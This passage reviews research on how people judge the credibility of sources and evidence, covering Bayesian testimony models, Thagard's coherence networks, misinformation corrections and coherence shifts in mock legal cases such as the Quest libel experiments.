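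The size of the effect depends heavily on a. If an unreliable source would report a wolf only one time in 15, instead of half the time, the report raises the probability of the .01 claim to about .27 and lowers reliability only to about .26. Under the formula, reliability rises whenever h is greater than a and falls whenever h is smaller. A claim can therefore be very improbable without making its source less credible. Suppose Anna says a car's number plate was KLM 4821. The prior probability of that exact number is tiny, but an unreliable witness inventing a number would be just as unlikely to choose it, so her credibility should stay the same.

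Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed a variant in which sources can be worse than random. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst possible source is uninformative, so its report leaves the claim's probability unchanged. Olsson and Angere let reliability range from always right to always wrong, so a listener can treat a report from a source that is worse than random as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues call such a source anti-reliable. If a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly only 20% of the time, its "yes" lowers a claim's probability from .50 to .20. Thagard's network can produce a similar effect, because accepting that the speaker is lying or mistaken counts directly against what she said.

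### How a claim changes the credibility of its source

Collins and colleagues tested these predictions with short scenarios on six topics. In one, participants read that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is either plenty to drink (an expected claim) or Valium (an unexpected one). They then learned that the claim came from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. A preliminary report with the same title (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) lists the other sources, including a retired meteorologist and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who both give the highest June temperature in Stockholm.

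Ninety-nine people, recruited mainly through Lund University in Sweden, rated how convincing each claim was before and after learning who had made it. Another 131 rated how reliable each source was before and after learning what it had claimed. The researchers then repeated both experiments, with minor changes, on 79 people each from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. All ratings ran from 0 to 10, and the average changes were:

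| Rating | Lund sample | Mechanical Turk sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, when the source was reliable | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, when the source was unreliable | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Source, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

All of these changes were statistically credible except the last, where the data were too uncertain to show whether there was an effect. The two samples may have differed on that change because the Lund participants found the unexpected claims more surprising. Before hearing about any source, they rated how convincing these claims were at 2.96 on average, while the Mechanical Turk participants rated them at 4.31. If we treat these ratings as probabilities of about .30 and .43, Bovens and Hartmann's model lowers a source's reliability from .70 to .58 for the Lund sample but only to .67 for the Mechanical Turk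 sample. The ratings aren't probabilities, but the model implies that a mildly surprising claim should lower a source's reliability only slightly.

Unreliable sources made claims less convincing in both samples. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson and Angere's model over Bovens and Hartmann's, since it suggests that people treated these sources as anti-reliable, meaning that their reports counted as evidence against the claim. A more modest explanation is that participants, who first saw each claim without a source, may have assumed that someone reasonably well informed had made it. Learning that it came from a five-year-old would remove that assumption and lower the rating, even for participants who thought the child's report was no evidence either way.

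Asking people to rate a source twice may also encourage them to change their rating. Another experiment with 416 people avoided this by never mentioning reliability. Participants read about a source making an expected or an unexpected claim to someone else. They then rated a second, neutral claim from the same source, for example that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks and strokes. A control group saw only the neutral claim. Ratings of the neutral claim were 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one, so people carry over an impression of a source from one claim to the next.

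Nearly all of that difference came from the unexpected claims. They lowered the rating of the next claim by 0.56 points compared with the control group, although the researchers did not consider this result conclusive by itself. Expected claims raised it by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. We would expect this from Thagard's account if people accept unsurprising claims on the default pathway without thinking about the source. Expected claims did raise credibility in the earlier experiments, but the researchers had asked those participants to think about credibility.

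The effect could contribute to disagreement between people. Suppose two listeners both think a speaker is 70% likely to be reliable. She makes a claim that one considers 80% likely and the other 20% likely. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, her report makes both listeners more confident in the claim, but the first now considers her 79% likely to be reliable and the second only 48%. If she then makes an unrelated claim that both consider 50% likely, the first listener's estimate rises to 89% and the second's to only 74%, so they now disagree about something they had agreed on before she spoke. If people also treat some sources as anti-reliable, as in Olsson and Angere's model, the same report can make one listener more confident in a claim and another less confident.

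These findings fit poorly with Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, an influential theory of persuasion. In its classic form, people who care about an issue think about the arguments, while people who don't rely on simple cues such as who is speaking. Later versions give sources more roles, but Collins and colleagues argue that the model still separates source and content too sharply. Their participants had no personal stake in cough remedies or Stockholm's weather, yet they used the content of a claim to judge its source. This objection does not apply to Thagard's two pathways, because people consider both the claim and the source on each.

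### Reading posts from trusted and distrusted sources

Reading times can show whether people respond to a source even when no one asks them about it. In a study of mock tweets in German, 64 participants, mostly university students, read about vaccination, climate change, the herbicide glyphosate and digital media in schools. About a week earlier, they had reported their own beliefs on these topics. Each tweet agreed or disagreed with those beliefs and was either in or out of character for its source. For example, Shell was in character when it attributed climate change to natural causes and out of character when it attributed it to human activity. The researchers classed in-character sources as trustworthy because their messages seemed authentic.

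The reading-time analysis used 49 of the participants. They spent an average of 9.4 seconds on tweets that contradicted their beliefs and 8.9 seconds on tweets that agreed with them. They spent 9.3 seconds on tweets from out-of-character sources and 9.0 seconds on tweets from in-character sources. When participants later rated the tweets' plausibility from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.23 to tweets that agreed with their beliefs and 3.03 to tweets that contradicted them, a difference of 2.2 points. Whether the source was in character made a difference of only 0.23 points.

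Other participants rated the credibility of the sources. When they agreed with a tweet, they gave its source an average rating of 4.93 if it was in character and 3.66 if it was out of character. This gap may have little to do with character. For someone who believes that people are changing the climate, the in-character source of a tweet they agree with would be something like Greenpeace, and the out-of-character source something like Shell. Such readers may simply trust Greenpeace more. The ratings are more striking for tweets that participants disagreed with, because those sources received about 3.2 whether or not they were in character. A trusted organisation seems to have lost its whole advantage when it said something that readers did not believe.

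Tweets that readers agreed with seemed less plausible when they came from out-of-character sources, which is also odd from a Bayesian point of view. A biased oil company would seldom say that people are changing the climate, so when it does, the statement should be strong evidence. Readers may have suspected that the company was only trying to improve its image.

In a second experiment, 72 participants read tweets from news outlets with good or bad reputations. Some of the tweets were plausible, while others were plainly false or repeated conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. A good reputation raised an outlet's credibility from 2.95 to 4.44, but a plausible tweet raised it from 2.57 to 4.82. The content of a single tweet therefore affected credibility more than the outlet's reputation did, though the false tweets were extreme enough to make almost any source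 look bad.

Research on expertise suggests that an expert source can make mildly implausible claims more plausible, but not clearly false ones. In experiments that Wertgen and Richter published in 2020, participants read about experts and non-experts who made true statements or false ones, such as that Newton devised the theory of relativity. They rated the false statements as slightly less plausible when an expert made them. A 2021 study by Wertgen and colleagues found the same for false statements, but experts made merely unlikely statements more plausible. Bovens and Hartmann's model can explain the benefit for unlikely statements. It can't explain why an expert would make a false statement seem less plausible, since no report in favour of a claim lowers its probability in that model. Perhaps participants were partly rating how strange it would be for a physicist to say such a thing.

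*The WHO Said What?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 83 Finnish university students, who stated their beliefs on eight controversial topics and then read 76 mock tweets about them. They read more slowly, and looked more at the source, when a credible source contradicted their beliefs or a non-credible source agreed with them. The German result for out-of-character sources may be the same effect, if readers find their own side's organisations credible and the other side's non-credible. An out-of-character source would then be either a credible one that contradicts the reader or a non-credible one that agrees.

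The Finnish result is consistent with the idea that people reflect when something doesn't fit, but not with Thagard's rule for when they do so. Under that rule, either an inconsistent claim or a doubtful source is enough to make people leave the default pathway, so an unbelievable claim from a doubtful source should make them reflect even more. Yet this combination was one of the easier ones to read. Coherence can explain this, since "this claim is false" and "this source is unreliable" fit together well and leave nothing to resolve. The rule might work better if a conflict between the source and the content triggered reflection, rather than a problem with either one. Slower reading is also only indirect evidence of reflection, because a few hundred extra milliseconds on a tweet leaves little time to compare many rival explanations.

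### News that goes against its outlet's slant

Petrova (2026), in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims*, describes two experiments that support a more hopeful conclusion about such conflicts. Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe of Purdue University published them in *Communication Research Reports* as *Partisanship and its effects on metacognitive effort, agreement, and misinformation detection*. Participants chose a news outlet from a list that labelled each one liberal or conservative. The researchers then randomly assigned them a liberal or conservative story about mask mandates or the teaching of critical race theory. Every story contained false claims.

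In the first experiment, with students, partisans who read a story that matched the outlet's slant tended to agree with it and consider it accurate. Those who read a story that went against the slant agreed with it less, rated it as less accurate, and reported more "metacognitive effort", meaning they monitored their own thinking more closely. The results were nearly the same in the second experiment, with a national sample of adults, and the effects were clearest among strong partisans. Jackson and Hoewe conclude that violated expectations make people better at detecting misinformation.

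The design doesn't really support this conclusion. Because every story contained false claims, a reader who had become suspicious of everything would look the same as a reader who had become better at telling true from false. Including stories without false claims would have distinguished the two. Partisans also tend to choose outlets on their own side, so a story that went against the outlet's slant usually went against the reader's views too, and readers may have rejected it because they disagreed with it. The researchers also measured effort by asking whether the story was surprising given its source and whether it matched expectations. These questions measure surprise, which doesn't necessarily mean that readers thought harder.

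### Accusations and corrections

A false claim can continue to affect people's reasoning after a clear correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One coherence-based explanation is that a correction may leave a gap in a person's understanding of events. Suppose a bribe is the only explanation anyone has offered for a politician's new yacht. If someone denies the bribe without explaining the yacht, the bribery hypothesis still has some support. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado note in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* that earlier theories predicted corrections would fail particularly when they offered no coherent alternative.

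*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen, 2020) argues that the effect can also be reasonable because of the sources involved. A correction is a second piece of testimony that contradicts the first, and a listener has to decide how far to trust each. Suppose, in Bovens and Hartmann's model, that a listener thinks there is a .30 chance that a politician took a bribe and a .70 chance that any given prosecutor is reliable. One prosecutor's accusation raises the probability of the bribe to .71. If a second prosecutor independently denies it, the probability returns to .30. But if the denial comes from someone with only a .40 chance of being reliable, the probability falls only to .51, so the listener can reasonably think the bribe more likely than she did before the accusation. Connor Desai and colleagues' own model also takes into account that a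 retraction comes after the misinformation and may depend on it.

A study of 101 people tested the idea. On average, participants accepted the assumptions that make continued influence reasonable, showed the effect, and lowered their opinion of sources that contradicted each other. But very few individuals made the full revision that the model requires. The averages are good evidence that people are sensitive to the right considerations, but not that they carry out the Bayesian calculation.

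Sanna and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in a political setting, where people might be less willing to accept a correction. They had 100 US Democrats and 100 US Republicans read a story about a politician called Henry Light, which described him as a Democrat or a Republican or did not mention his party. One prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and later another said that he had not. Participants rated the probability that he had taken the bribe three times, from 0 to 100. They also estimated how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to make the accusation if Light was guilty and if he was innocent. The researchers used these estimates to build a Bayesian network for each participant.

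The accusation raised belief in the bribe by only 7 to 9 points, and the correction brought it back to within 3 points of its starting level. This happened whether Light belonged to the participant's party, the other party or neither, so there was no sign of continued influence. After the accusation, participants who read that Light belonged to their own party or the other party believed in the bribe less than their networks predicted. After the correction, their beliefs did not differ significantly from the predictions. Across individuals, predicted and actual beliefs correlated at .51, so the networks left most of the differences between people unexplained.

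Politics did affect how people judged the accuser. Before reading the story, participants rated the reliability of prosecutors in general. They rated the accuser about 18 points lower than this when he accused a politician from their own party, about 10 points lower when the politician came from the other party, and about 18 points lower when the story gave no party. Sanna and colleagues conclude that people downgraded the accuser more when the accusation conflicted with their politics. Compared with the no-party case, however, participants were more lenient when he accused the other side but no harsher when he accused their own.

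A Bayesian could explain part of this leniency without bias, since participants considered the bribe more likely when the politician came from the other party. In Bovens and Hartmann's simple model, with the numbers above, two contradictory reports lower the accuser's reliability to .25 and the corrector's to .58. Participants instead rated the correcting prosecutor about as reliable as prosecutors in general, so they seem to have attributed the contradiction entirely to the accuser.

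### Thagard on misinformation

Thagard's *Falsehoods Fly* (2024) examines misinformation about subjects such as COVID-19, climate change and the war in Ukraine. According to Publishers Weekly's review, his AIMS theory distinguishes information from misinformation by how people acquire, infer, remember and spread it. Good information comes from systematic observation and careful experiments, while misinformation may come from selected anecdotes or fake experts. People infer misinformation through motivated reasoning, in which what they want to believe affects what they conclude. A reader who sees a post online can rarely observe any of these processes, so she still has to judge the source's credibility from what she knows about it and what it says.

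Winsberg (2024), in a hostile review of the book, objects that Thagard makes it look far too easy to tell which claims are well supported. One example is the origin of COVID-19. Thagard argues that spread from animals easily explains why the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, whereas a laboratory leak requires extra assumptions about how the virus reached the market. His theory of coherence favors the simpler explanation. Winsberg replies that investigators concentrated their early search on the market and people connected with it, which could also explain the cluster. If he is right, the cluster is weaker evidence for the animal hypothesis, and a network that omitted this rival explanation would give the wrong result.

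Thagard and Winsberg also judge each other's side partly by its conclusions. Thagard attributes continued belief in a laboratory leak to a desire to blame China. Winsberg, who thinks a leak is very likely, treats Thagard's confidence about this and other pandemic questions as a reason to distrust the book. Both models of testimony predict that people who disagree about a claim will come to disagree about who is credible.

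## Coherence shifts: evidence re-rated to fit the conclusion

In the wolf network, ECHO's rejection of the husky hypothesis slightly lowered the activation of Anna's report, which that hypothesis explained. If people reason in a similar way, then as someone comes to believe the wolf hypothesis, they should rate the evidence for it more highly and the evidence against it less highly. Psychologists call this change a coherence shift.

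Most theories of judgement do not allow for coherence shifts. Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, point out that Bayesian models and weighted averages both run in one direction. The reasoner judges the strength of each piece of evidence and then combines the pieces, so the conclusion does not affect how the evidence is rated.

*The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) describes coherence-based reasoning as a network that works much like ECHO. If conclusion A gains a small early lead over conclusion B, the evidence for A comes to seem stronger, which strengthens A further and weakens B. By the time the network settles, one conclusion is strong and the other weak, even if they started almost level. This would explain how people can become confident about a close case.

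To detect a shift, researchers need to know what people thought of the evidence before they had a conclusion to fit it to. They first ask about each point separately, in short, unrelated stories. They then put the same points into a single case, ask people to decide it, and repeat the questions.

### The Quest case

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) used this design with 54 UCLA students. The students first answered questions about companies, people and policies on a scale from −5 to 5. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, they read about Quest, a software company that was suing an investor, Jack Smith, for libel. Smith had posted a negative message about Quest on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price then plummeted, and the company went bankrupt.

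The two sides disagreed on six points:

- whether Smith's message was well founded
- whether the message or bad management caused the collapse
- whether Smith acted out of spite or to protect other investors
- whether he had broken a company regulation
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not

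The students gave a verdict, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and answered the earlier questions again, now about Quest and Smith. The main analysis left out six students who changed sides partway through. Of the other 48, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the case was about as balanced as the researchers had hoped. Yet 75% of these students gave one of the two highest confidence ratings.

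Holyoak and Simon scored the ratings so that positive numbers favoured Quest. Before reading the case, the students who would later find for Quest averaged .37 and those who would find for Smith averaged −.20, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Afterwards, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56.

This divergence is not enough to show that the verdict affected the evidence. The case adds detail, so a student might read some points differently the second time for reasons unconnected with the verdict. If most of these changes happened to favour Quest, she would find for Quest. The two groups would then move apart even if influence ran only from the evidence to the verdict. But in that case, her opinion on one point should still tell us little about her opinion on another. In fact, the points became strongly correlated:

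| Pair of judgements | Correlation before the case | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Message was unfounded / message caused the collapse | −.02 | .34 |
| Message caused the collapse / Internet is like a newspaper | −.30 | .53 |
| Internet is like a newspaper / verdict for Quest | −.03 | .68 |
| Message caused the collapse / verdict for Quest | .14 | .68 |

Before the case, only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive. Afterwards, 20 were. At first, students mildly agreed with both analogies, that the Internet resembles a newspaper and that it resembles a telephone system, and the two ratings were weakly correlated (.28). After the verdict the correlation was −.65, because the analogies had become arguments for opposite sides, although nothing in the case makes them incompatible.

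One early opinion did predict the verdict. Before the case, future Quest supporters rated the statement that the law ought to regulate communication over the Internet 1.96 on average, while future Smith supporters rated it −1.09. Holyoak and Simon suggest that some students' other opinions developed from this one. To show that such a small difference could be enough, they ran a variant of ECHO called Co3, which omits some of Thagard's principles, such as simplicity. Their imaginary student had weak, mixed opinions and opposed regulation slightly more strongly than anything else. Once they added the links that the case creates, the verdict for Smith reached an activation of .92, and the network accepted every argument on his side and rejected every argument on Quest's. They chose the links themselves and did not try to match the students' exact ratings, so the simulation shows only that the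 mechanism could produce this pattern.

### Before the verdict or after it?

To test Festinger's view that people adjust their opinions only after a decision, Holyoak and Simon asked 30 of the 54 students to delay their verdict, telling them that another judge would soon decide a related case. While waiting, these students stated which way they were leaning and rated all the points. They then learned that the other judge would not give a verdict and that they had to decide by themselves.

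Nearly the whole shift had occurred by the time of these interim ratings. The scores did not change significantly between then and the final ratings, although average confidence rose from 3.36 to 3.91. These figures leave out the six students who changed sides, all of whom were in this group, so the interim and final ratings look more alike than they were. Their changes of side also show that a stated leaning was not always a firm decision.

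Stating a leaning might still have committed some students to it. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, therefore asked half of a new group of 50 to rate the points before stating any leaning. That half's ratings shifted as much as the other half's.

In two further experiments, many students had no reason to expect a decision at all. The researchers told 125 students that they were studying memory for legal arguments. In the other experiment, they told some students to read the case because someone would give them more information later, some to prepare to explain it to another student, and some to prepare to judge it. The table gives the difference in average score between students who eventually found for Quest and those who found for Smith:

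| What the students expected to do | Before the case | After reading it | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict later | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Remember the arguments | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Learn more, explain the case, or judge it | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

In the last experiment, the size of the shift did not depend on which of the three tasks students expected. Another 25 students answered the first set of questions twice without seeing the case, and their answers did not shift, so repeating the questions did not cause the shift in the other students.

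These results are strong evidence against Festinger's view that people adjust their assessment of the evidence only after committing to a decision. Reading a dispute carefully seems to be enough to make people take sides. The results are weaker evidence for Holyoak and Simon's further claim that the shift helps to produce the verdict. The shift could come before a student's stated verdict without causing it, because she might privately make up her mind while reading and adjust her view of the evidence straight away.

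### How far a shift spreads

In their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed one piece of information and looked for effects on other judgments. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructively criticising companies he invested in, while the others read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. The second description made students much more likely to think he had acted from spite, and it raised the share of verdicts for Quest from 28% to 78%.

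Any sensible theory would predict those effects. Coherence-based reasoning also predicts changes on points unrelated to Smith's character, since his bad character supports a verdict for Quest, and that verdict supports all of Quest's other arguments. The two groups' average scores on those other points were similar before the case but then diverged, moving from −.27 to .93 among students who read about the unscrupulous Smith and from .01 to −.71 among the rest.

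But the effect was clearest where Smith's character was relevant. Students who read about his bad record were more likely to think that his message was unfounded, that it had caused the collapse, and that he had broken the regulation. A record of libel is a good reason to doubt a new accusation from him. His past has no logical bearing on free speech or the newspaper analogy. The two groups differed in the predicted direction on both, but neither difference was significant by itself.

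Holyoak and Simon tested whether a bad record simply made Smith less credible. They fitted statistical credibility models, in which his record affected several points directly. These fitted the data worse than the coherence model, in which his record directly affected only his motive and its influence spread from there through the verdict. The comparison was slightly biased towards the coherence model, because after seeing the results they improved it by adding a link between the judgements of truth and cause, but did not add that link to the credibility models. Without the link, the coherence model also departed significantly from the data, though it still fitted somewhat better than its rivals.

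The same students then decided a second case, about a bonus for the employees of an Internet company. The bonus depended partly on whether the company was more like the local newspaper or the local telephone company, and partly on whether the employees or a new computer system deserved the credit for its profits. The researchers varied which side used which analogy. Students who had favoured the newspaper analogy in the Quest case tended to favour it again (a correlation of .45). Smith's past had a detectable but tiny effect, estimated at .04 of a standard deviation, on who got credit for the profits, an issue six steps away in the researchers' model. Neither Smith's past nor the Quest verdict had a significant effect on the verdict in the second case.

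### Misremembering earlier opinions

People could notice that their views had changed if they remembered what they first thought of the evidence. In Holyoak and Simon's second experiment, nineteen students answered the first questions, judged a shortened version of the Quest case a week later, and tried to reproduce their original answers a week after that. Holyoak and Simon instructed them not to give the answers they now believed were right.

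The students who had found for Smith originally gave ratings that averaged −.30, but the ratings they remembered giving averaged −1.32. For the students who had found for Quest, the two averages were almost the same. With so few students, the difference between the two groups' memories was not quite statistically significant.

The third experiment repeated the memory test with 63 students after only half an hour. The Quest supporters remembered having been more favourable to Quest than they had been (.16 instead of −.10), and the Smith supporters remembered having been less favourable (−.81 instead of −.34). The students' memories blended their old and new opinions, correlating .52 with their first answers and .57 with their answers after the verdict. A juror with such a memory would tend to think the evidence had always looked this way to her, which could make it hard to correct for a shift.

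### Murder evidence and general beliefs

The Quest case mixes facts with questions of policy. Read and colleagues instead used a murder case, with 334 online participants. In one of the opening stories, a woman identifies the man who left flowers on a colleague's desk. In the murder case, a technician identifies the defendant as the man he saw hurrying out of an office. Both times, participants rated how far the identification could be trusted and whether people are generally accurate when identifying someone they have seen once or twice before.

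About 36% of participants convicted the defendant. Those who convicted him shifted their ratings of the evidence towards guilt, and those who acquitted him shifted theirs towards innocence. Deciding the case also shifted their general beliefs, such as those about eyewitnesses, in the same direction but by less.

The effect on general beliefs may depend on the subject. In a companion study, 183 people judged whether a couple would stay together. They re-rated particular events in the relationship to fit their prediction, but their general beliefs about relationships showed no shift. Telling some of them that the task measured their social intelligence, which should have made them try harder, did not change how far their ratings of events shifted.

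*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) reports five studies that used a complicated legal case. Changing the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof changed how many people chose each verdict, but the pattern of shifts stayed the same. When people changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed with it. In the most informative study, the researchers assigned each participant a verdict, which strongly affected how participants evaluated the evidence. Because participants did not choose the verdict, differences in how they first read the evidence cannot explain this effect. The study is therefore better evidence than the correlations in the Quest experiments that conclusions affect how people evaluate evidence.

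A 2015 experiment by Simon and colleagues shows how one piece of evidence can change how people judge the rest. The analysis covered 538 people who judged the case of Jason Wells, an employee accused of murdering a security guard during a theft. An eyewitness who identified Wells was either "absolutely certain" or "not certain at all". The conviction rate was 35% with the uncertain witness and 61% with the certain one. The certain witness also made the fingerprint evidence and other signs of guilt seem stronger, and the alibi and other signs of innocence seem weaker, each by about a third of a standard deviation.

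The wording of some questions may have exaggerated this effect. One asked whether the forensic examiner's testimony "proves that Jason Wells committed the crime". Someone who had become convinced of his guilt might agree for that reason, without finding the fingerprint more convincing. The alibi question is less open to this objection. Someone had seen Wells at a swimming event about 40 minutes after the crime, and the drive there typically takes 45 minutes at that time of day. Participants rated how unlikely it was that he could have got there in time if he had committed the crime. The witness's confidence is no evidence about evening traffic, yet participants' general beliefs, including whether aggressive driving can shorten such a journey much, also shifted towards their verdicts. The comparison with probability in a later section addresses whether such shifts are always errors.

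### Taking a side

Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested whether being assigned to argue for the prosecution or the defence changes what people believe. They gave 149 students in Bonn a version of the Wells case without the murder, in which the defendant was accused only of theft. The students played interns for one side and spent 20 minutes sketching an argument. They then predicted how a real German court had decided the case. A correct answer earned them an extra €5, so they had nothing to gain at this stage from favouring their side.

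Even so, 64% of the prosecution interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence interns. The prosecution interns also thought it more likely that the defendant had taken the money (66% against 50%). In a second experiment, a correct prediction could earn €100, which the researchers paid in one case out of ten. The difference in predicted convictions was still 16 percentage points. The evidence for a difference in predictions is not very strong, because the first result was significant only in a one-sided test and the second narrowly missed even that standard. The difference in estimates of guilt in the first experiment is more convincing.

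The interns changed their view of the evidence mainly by discounting evidence against their side. On a 1,000-point scale, prosecution interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points and raised their ratings of the evidence for guilt by only 10. Defence interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 55 points and of the evidence for innocence by 16. What the interns chose to reread did not explain the effect of their role.

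Engel and Glöckner conclude that the shifts produced the biased predictions. This fits their finding that the effect of the role disappeared once they took the shifts into account. But the interns re-rated the evidence after making their predictions, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit a prediction they had already made.

Interns who took longer over their predictions showed no clear effect of their role. Careful thought may have reduced the bias, or people who were less biased to begin with may have found the question harder and so taken longer. The second experiment did not settle which explanation is right, because the link between time and bias was no longer significant.

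Reminding people to think neutrally may not help much. In *Extension*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favoured their own side, and the bias did not shrink when they were reminded that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy does. The students had no history with these disputes, unlike the supporters and opponents of the death penalty in the next section.

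Spamann (2024) avoids calling this motivated reasoning, because the bias continues after people give up the role and with it any motive to distort the evidence. Coherence-based reasoning can explain why the bias continues, since the role tips the network towards one side and the re-rated evidence then keeps it there. But the motive may outlast the role, because people who have just spent 20 minutes arguing for a client may still want him to win.

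### Emotional coherence and the Simpson verdict

The networks so far contain only beliefs, but people often have feelings about what they are judging. Thagard extended his theory to feelings with a program called HOTCO, short for "hot coherence". Besides its activation, each unit in HOTCO has a valence, which shows how good or bad it seems to the person. Valence spreads along links as activation does. The valence that unit j receives from its neighbours is:

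Σ_i w_ij × v_i × a_i

Here, v_i is the neighbour's valence, and w_ij and a_i are the link's weight and the neighbour's activation, as in ECHO. A neighbour therefore passes on strong feelings only if the person accepts it. For example, if Anna's friend loves the idea of wolves returning to the city and thinks her report means that they have, the report will seem like good news to him.

A later version of HOTCO also lets valence affect activation, so a person's feelings about a claim can influence whether they accept it. This matters most when the evidence for competing hypotheses is nearly balanced. Adding the observation that nobody has recorded a wolf for a century made the wolf and husky hypotheses tie in ECHO, so any support from the friend's hopes would put the wolf ahead.

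Thagard used this version to explain why a Los Angeles jury in 1995 acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. The prosecution relied heavily on blood evidence, while the defence argued that the police had planted evidence. In a 2003 article, Thagard compared four explanations of the acquittal: explanatory coherence, Bayesian probability, wishful thinking and emotional coherence. On his account of the evidence, ECHO favoured guilt. When he added positive feelings about Simpson and negative feelings about the Los Angeles police, HOTCO favoured innocence.

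Emotional coherence differs from wishful thinking because feelings alone do not decide what people believe. Jurors who distrusted the police still needed the story that evidence was planted to explain the blood, and their distrust made that story easier to accept. Someone with the same feelings but no such story would find it harder to acquit.

The explanation is plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. Thagard already knew the verdict when he chose which feelings to include. The legal standard of proof is also much higher than the program's threshold, so a juror could think Simpson was probably guilty and still vote to acquit, even if emotion played no part.

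### Sympathy and motivation

Experiments can test the role of feelings better than a single trial can, because researchers can change how people feel while keeping the evidence the same. Simon and colleagues did this in two of their 2015 experiments. Participants played a university official who had to decide whether a student, Debbie Miller, had cheated in an exam. The evidence was ambiguous. For example, she had crouched over her papers, which might mean she was hiding notes or that her back hurt.

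In the sympathy experiment, some participants also read that a driver had killed Debbie's younger brother four months earlier. Of these participants, 30% decided that she had cheated, compared with 48% of the others. Those who read about the death also considered the signs of guilt weaker and the signs of innocence stronger, liked her more, and were less angry with her.

The 18-point difference is probably an overestimate. The researchers left out 47 people, nearly all for saying that experiencing a tragedy makes a person more likely to cheat. They had asked only the participants who read about the death, so people with the same opinion stayed in the other group. With the 47 included, about 36% of those who read about the death found Debbie guilty, and the difference falls to about 12 points.

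It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to sympathy. The story raised reported sympathy by only about a fifth of a standard deviation but lowered the estimated likelihood of cheating by about two-fifths. If the story worked only through sympathy, we would expect sympathy to change more than the estimate did, unless the questions measured sympathy poorly. Lower anger or some other reaction may have contributed.

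In the motivation experiment, some participants read that earlier cheats had benefited at the expense of honest students and damaged the university's reputation. Others read that the university had been overzealous and had hurt innocent students, and a third group read a mixture. The first message made people want the university to win, and 59% of them found Debbie guilty, compared with 43% of the third group. The second message did not change what people wanted, and 39% of those who read it found her guilty, which was not clearly different from the third group's result.

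These messages may also have worked as evidence. If many students have cheated successfully, cheating is probably more common, and if the university has accused innocent people, its accusations are less reliable. A Bayesian with no feelings about the case might therefore shift their judgment in the same direction. The brother's death is a better test of the effect of feelings because it has little bearing on whether Debbie copied from her notes.

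Simon and colleagues then built a network that linked facts, feelings and verdicts. To compare it with the sympathy experiment, they calculated how much each of eight measures differed between the two groups. These differences correlated at .68 with the corresponding differences in the network's activation. For the motivation experiment, the correlation was .86. They present the simulations as evidence that such a network could explain the results.

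A correlation of .68 across only eight measures is not quite significant by the usual standard. The test is also easy to pass, because five of the measures should move one way and three the other. If we express the participants' changes in standard deviations, predicting only the direction of each change, without a network, gives a correlation of about .97. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the simulations for a link between feelings and judgements of fact.

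### How general and how lasting are the shifts?

Coherence shifts also occur outside trials. The Quest researchers note that J. Edward Russo and colleagues found similar changes when people compared consumer products, and called them predecisional information distortion. According to *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, people also change their view of an apartment's features while choosing between apartments, and reassess the credibility of well-known weather forecasts. The forecast result suggests that a conclusion can change how much people trust a source, as the networks for testimony imply.

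In *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015), 306 mock jurors evaluated several pieces of evidence at various points in a criminal case, and their evaluations also shifted markedly. But nearly all of these experiments used students or members of the public, so they only weakly indicate how much an experienced judge would change her view of the evidence.

The shifts may be temporary. Engel and Glöckner cite a 2008 study by Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues in which they disappeared after some time, and suggest that a cooling-off period might remove the bias that comes from a role. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues more generally that courts could introduce procedures to reduce such errors. If the shifts do fade, a pause before the verdict would let jurors reassess the evidence with less bias, while a pause afterwards could leave them with a verdict that the evidence seemed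 to support less strongly.

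## Prior beliefs and the judgement of evidence and arguments

Participants in the Quest experiments took sides while reading about a dispute that was new to them, but on political questions most people take sides long before they see the evidence. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied how people who had already taken sides judged mixed evidence.

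They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a better method could not explain why one side preferred a study. The students first saw a study's result, then its details, some criticisms and a reply to them. They rated the study on two scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the averages:

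| Rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence: how well done | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding no deterrence: how well done | −1.6 | −0.3 |
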